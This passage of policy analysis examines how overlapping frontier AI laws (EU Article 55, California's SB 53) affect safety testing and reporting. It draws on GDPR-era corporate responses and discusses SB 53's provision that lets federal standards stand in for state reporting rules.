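A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many places. Even if California, New York and Illinois all repealed their frontier laws, a company offering the same model in Europe would still have to test it under Article 55. Once it had paid for those tests, it would gain little by skipping them for American customers.

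Other practices are required in only one jurisdiction. Developers would stop reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services if the duty to do so ended. If only the EU's rules remained, the public would probably see less of developers' frameworks and model reports, because the EU's code of practice mainly has developers send these to the AI Office and publish summaries where doing so helps to assess or reduce risks. The EU's rules are also weaker for a model that a company never puts on the European market, whereas SB 53 makes large developers report on risks from internal use.

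Privacy law offers some evidence of how companies behave when only one large market regulates them. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, Microsoft announced that it would extend the regulation's main rights to consumers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's shortly before the regulation took effect, so that the new rules would not cover them. A company can also keep a product out of a market with strict rules, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new AI model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

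Overlap therefore seems to protect testing better than it protects reporting or publication, and only while the developer wants to sell in the remaining strict markets. California's cities and counties can't provide a backup, because SB 53 bars them from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

Lawmakers can weaken the protection that overlapping rules provide by accepting compliance with one as compliance with another. SB 53 allows this for incident reports, with safeguards. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. If it breaks that document's requirements, it also breaks California law, so even nonbinding federal guidance would become enforceable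 in the state.

If the federal government weakened the document below California's standard, the office would have to revoke the designation, and the state's own reporting duty would apply again. A governor who wanted less reporting could have the office delay the revocation, since a developer counts as compliant until then. But the federal government could not end California's reporting duty just by changing its guidance.

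In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as meeting the state's requirements if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have saved companies some duplicate work, but it would also have let the drafters of the EU code, or the officials negotiating a federal agreement, lower California's standard without a vote by the state legislature.
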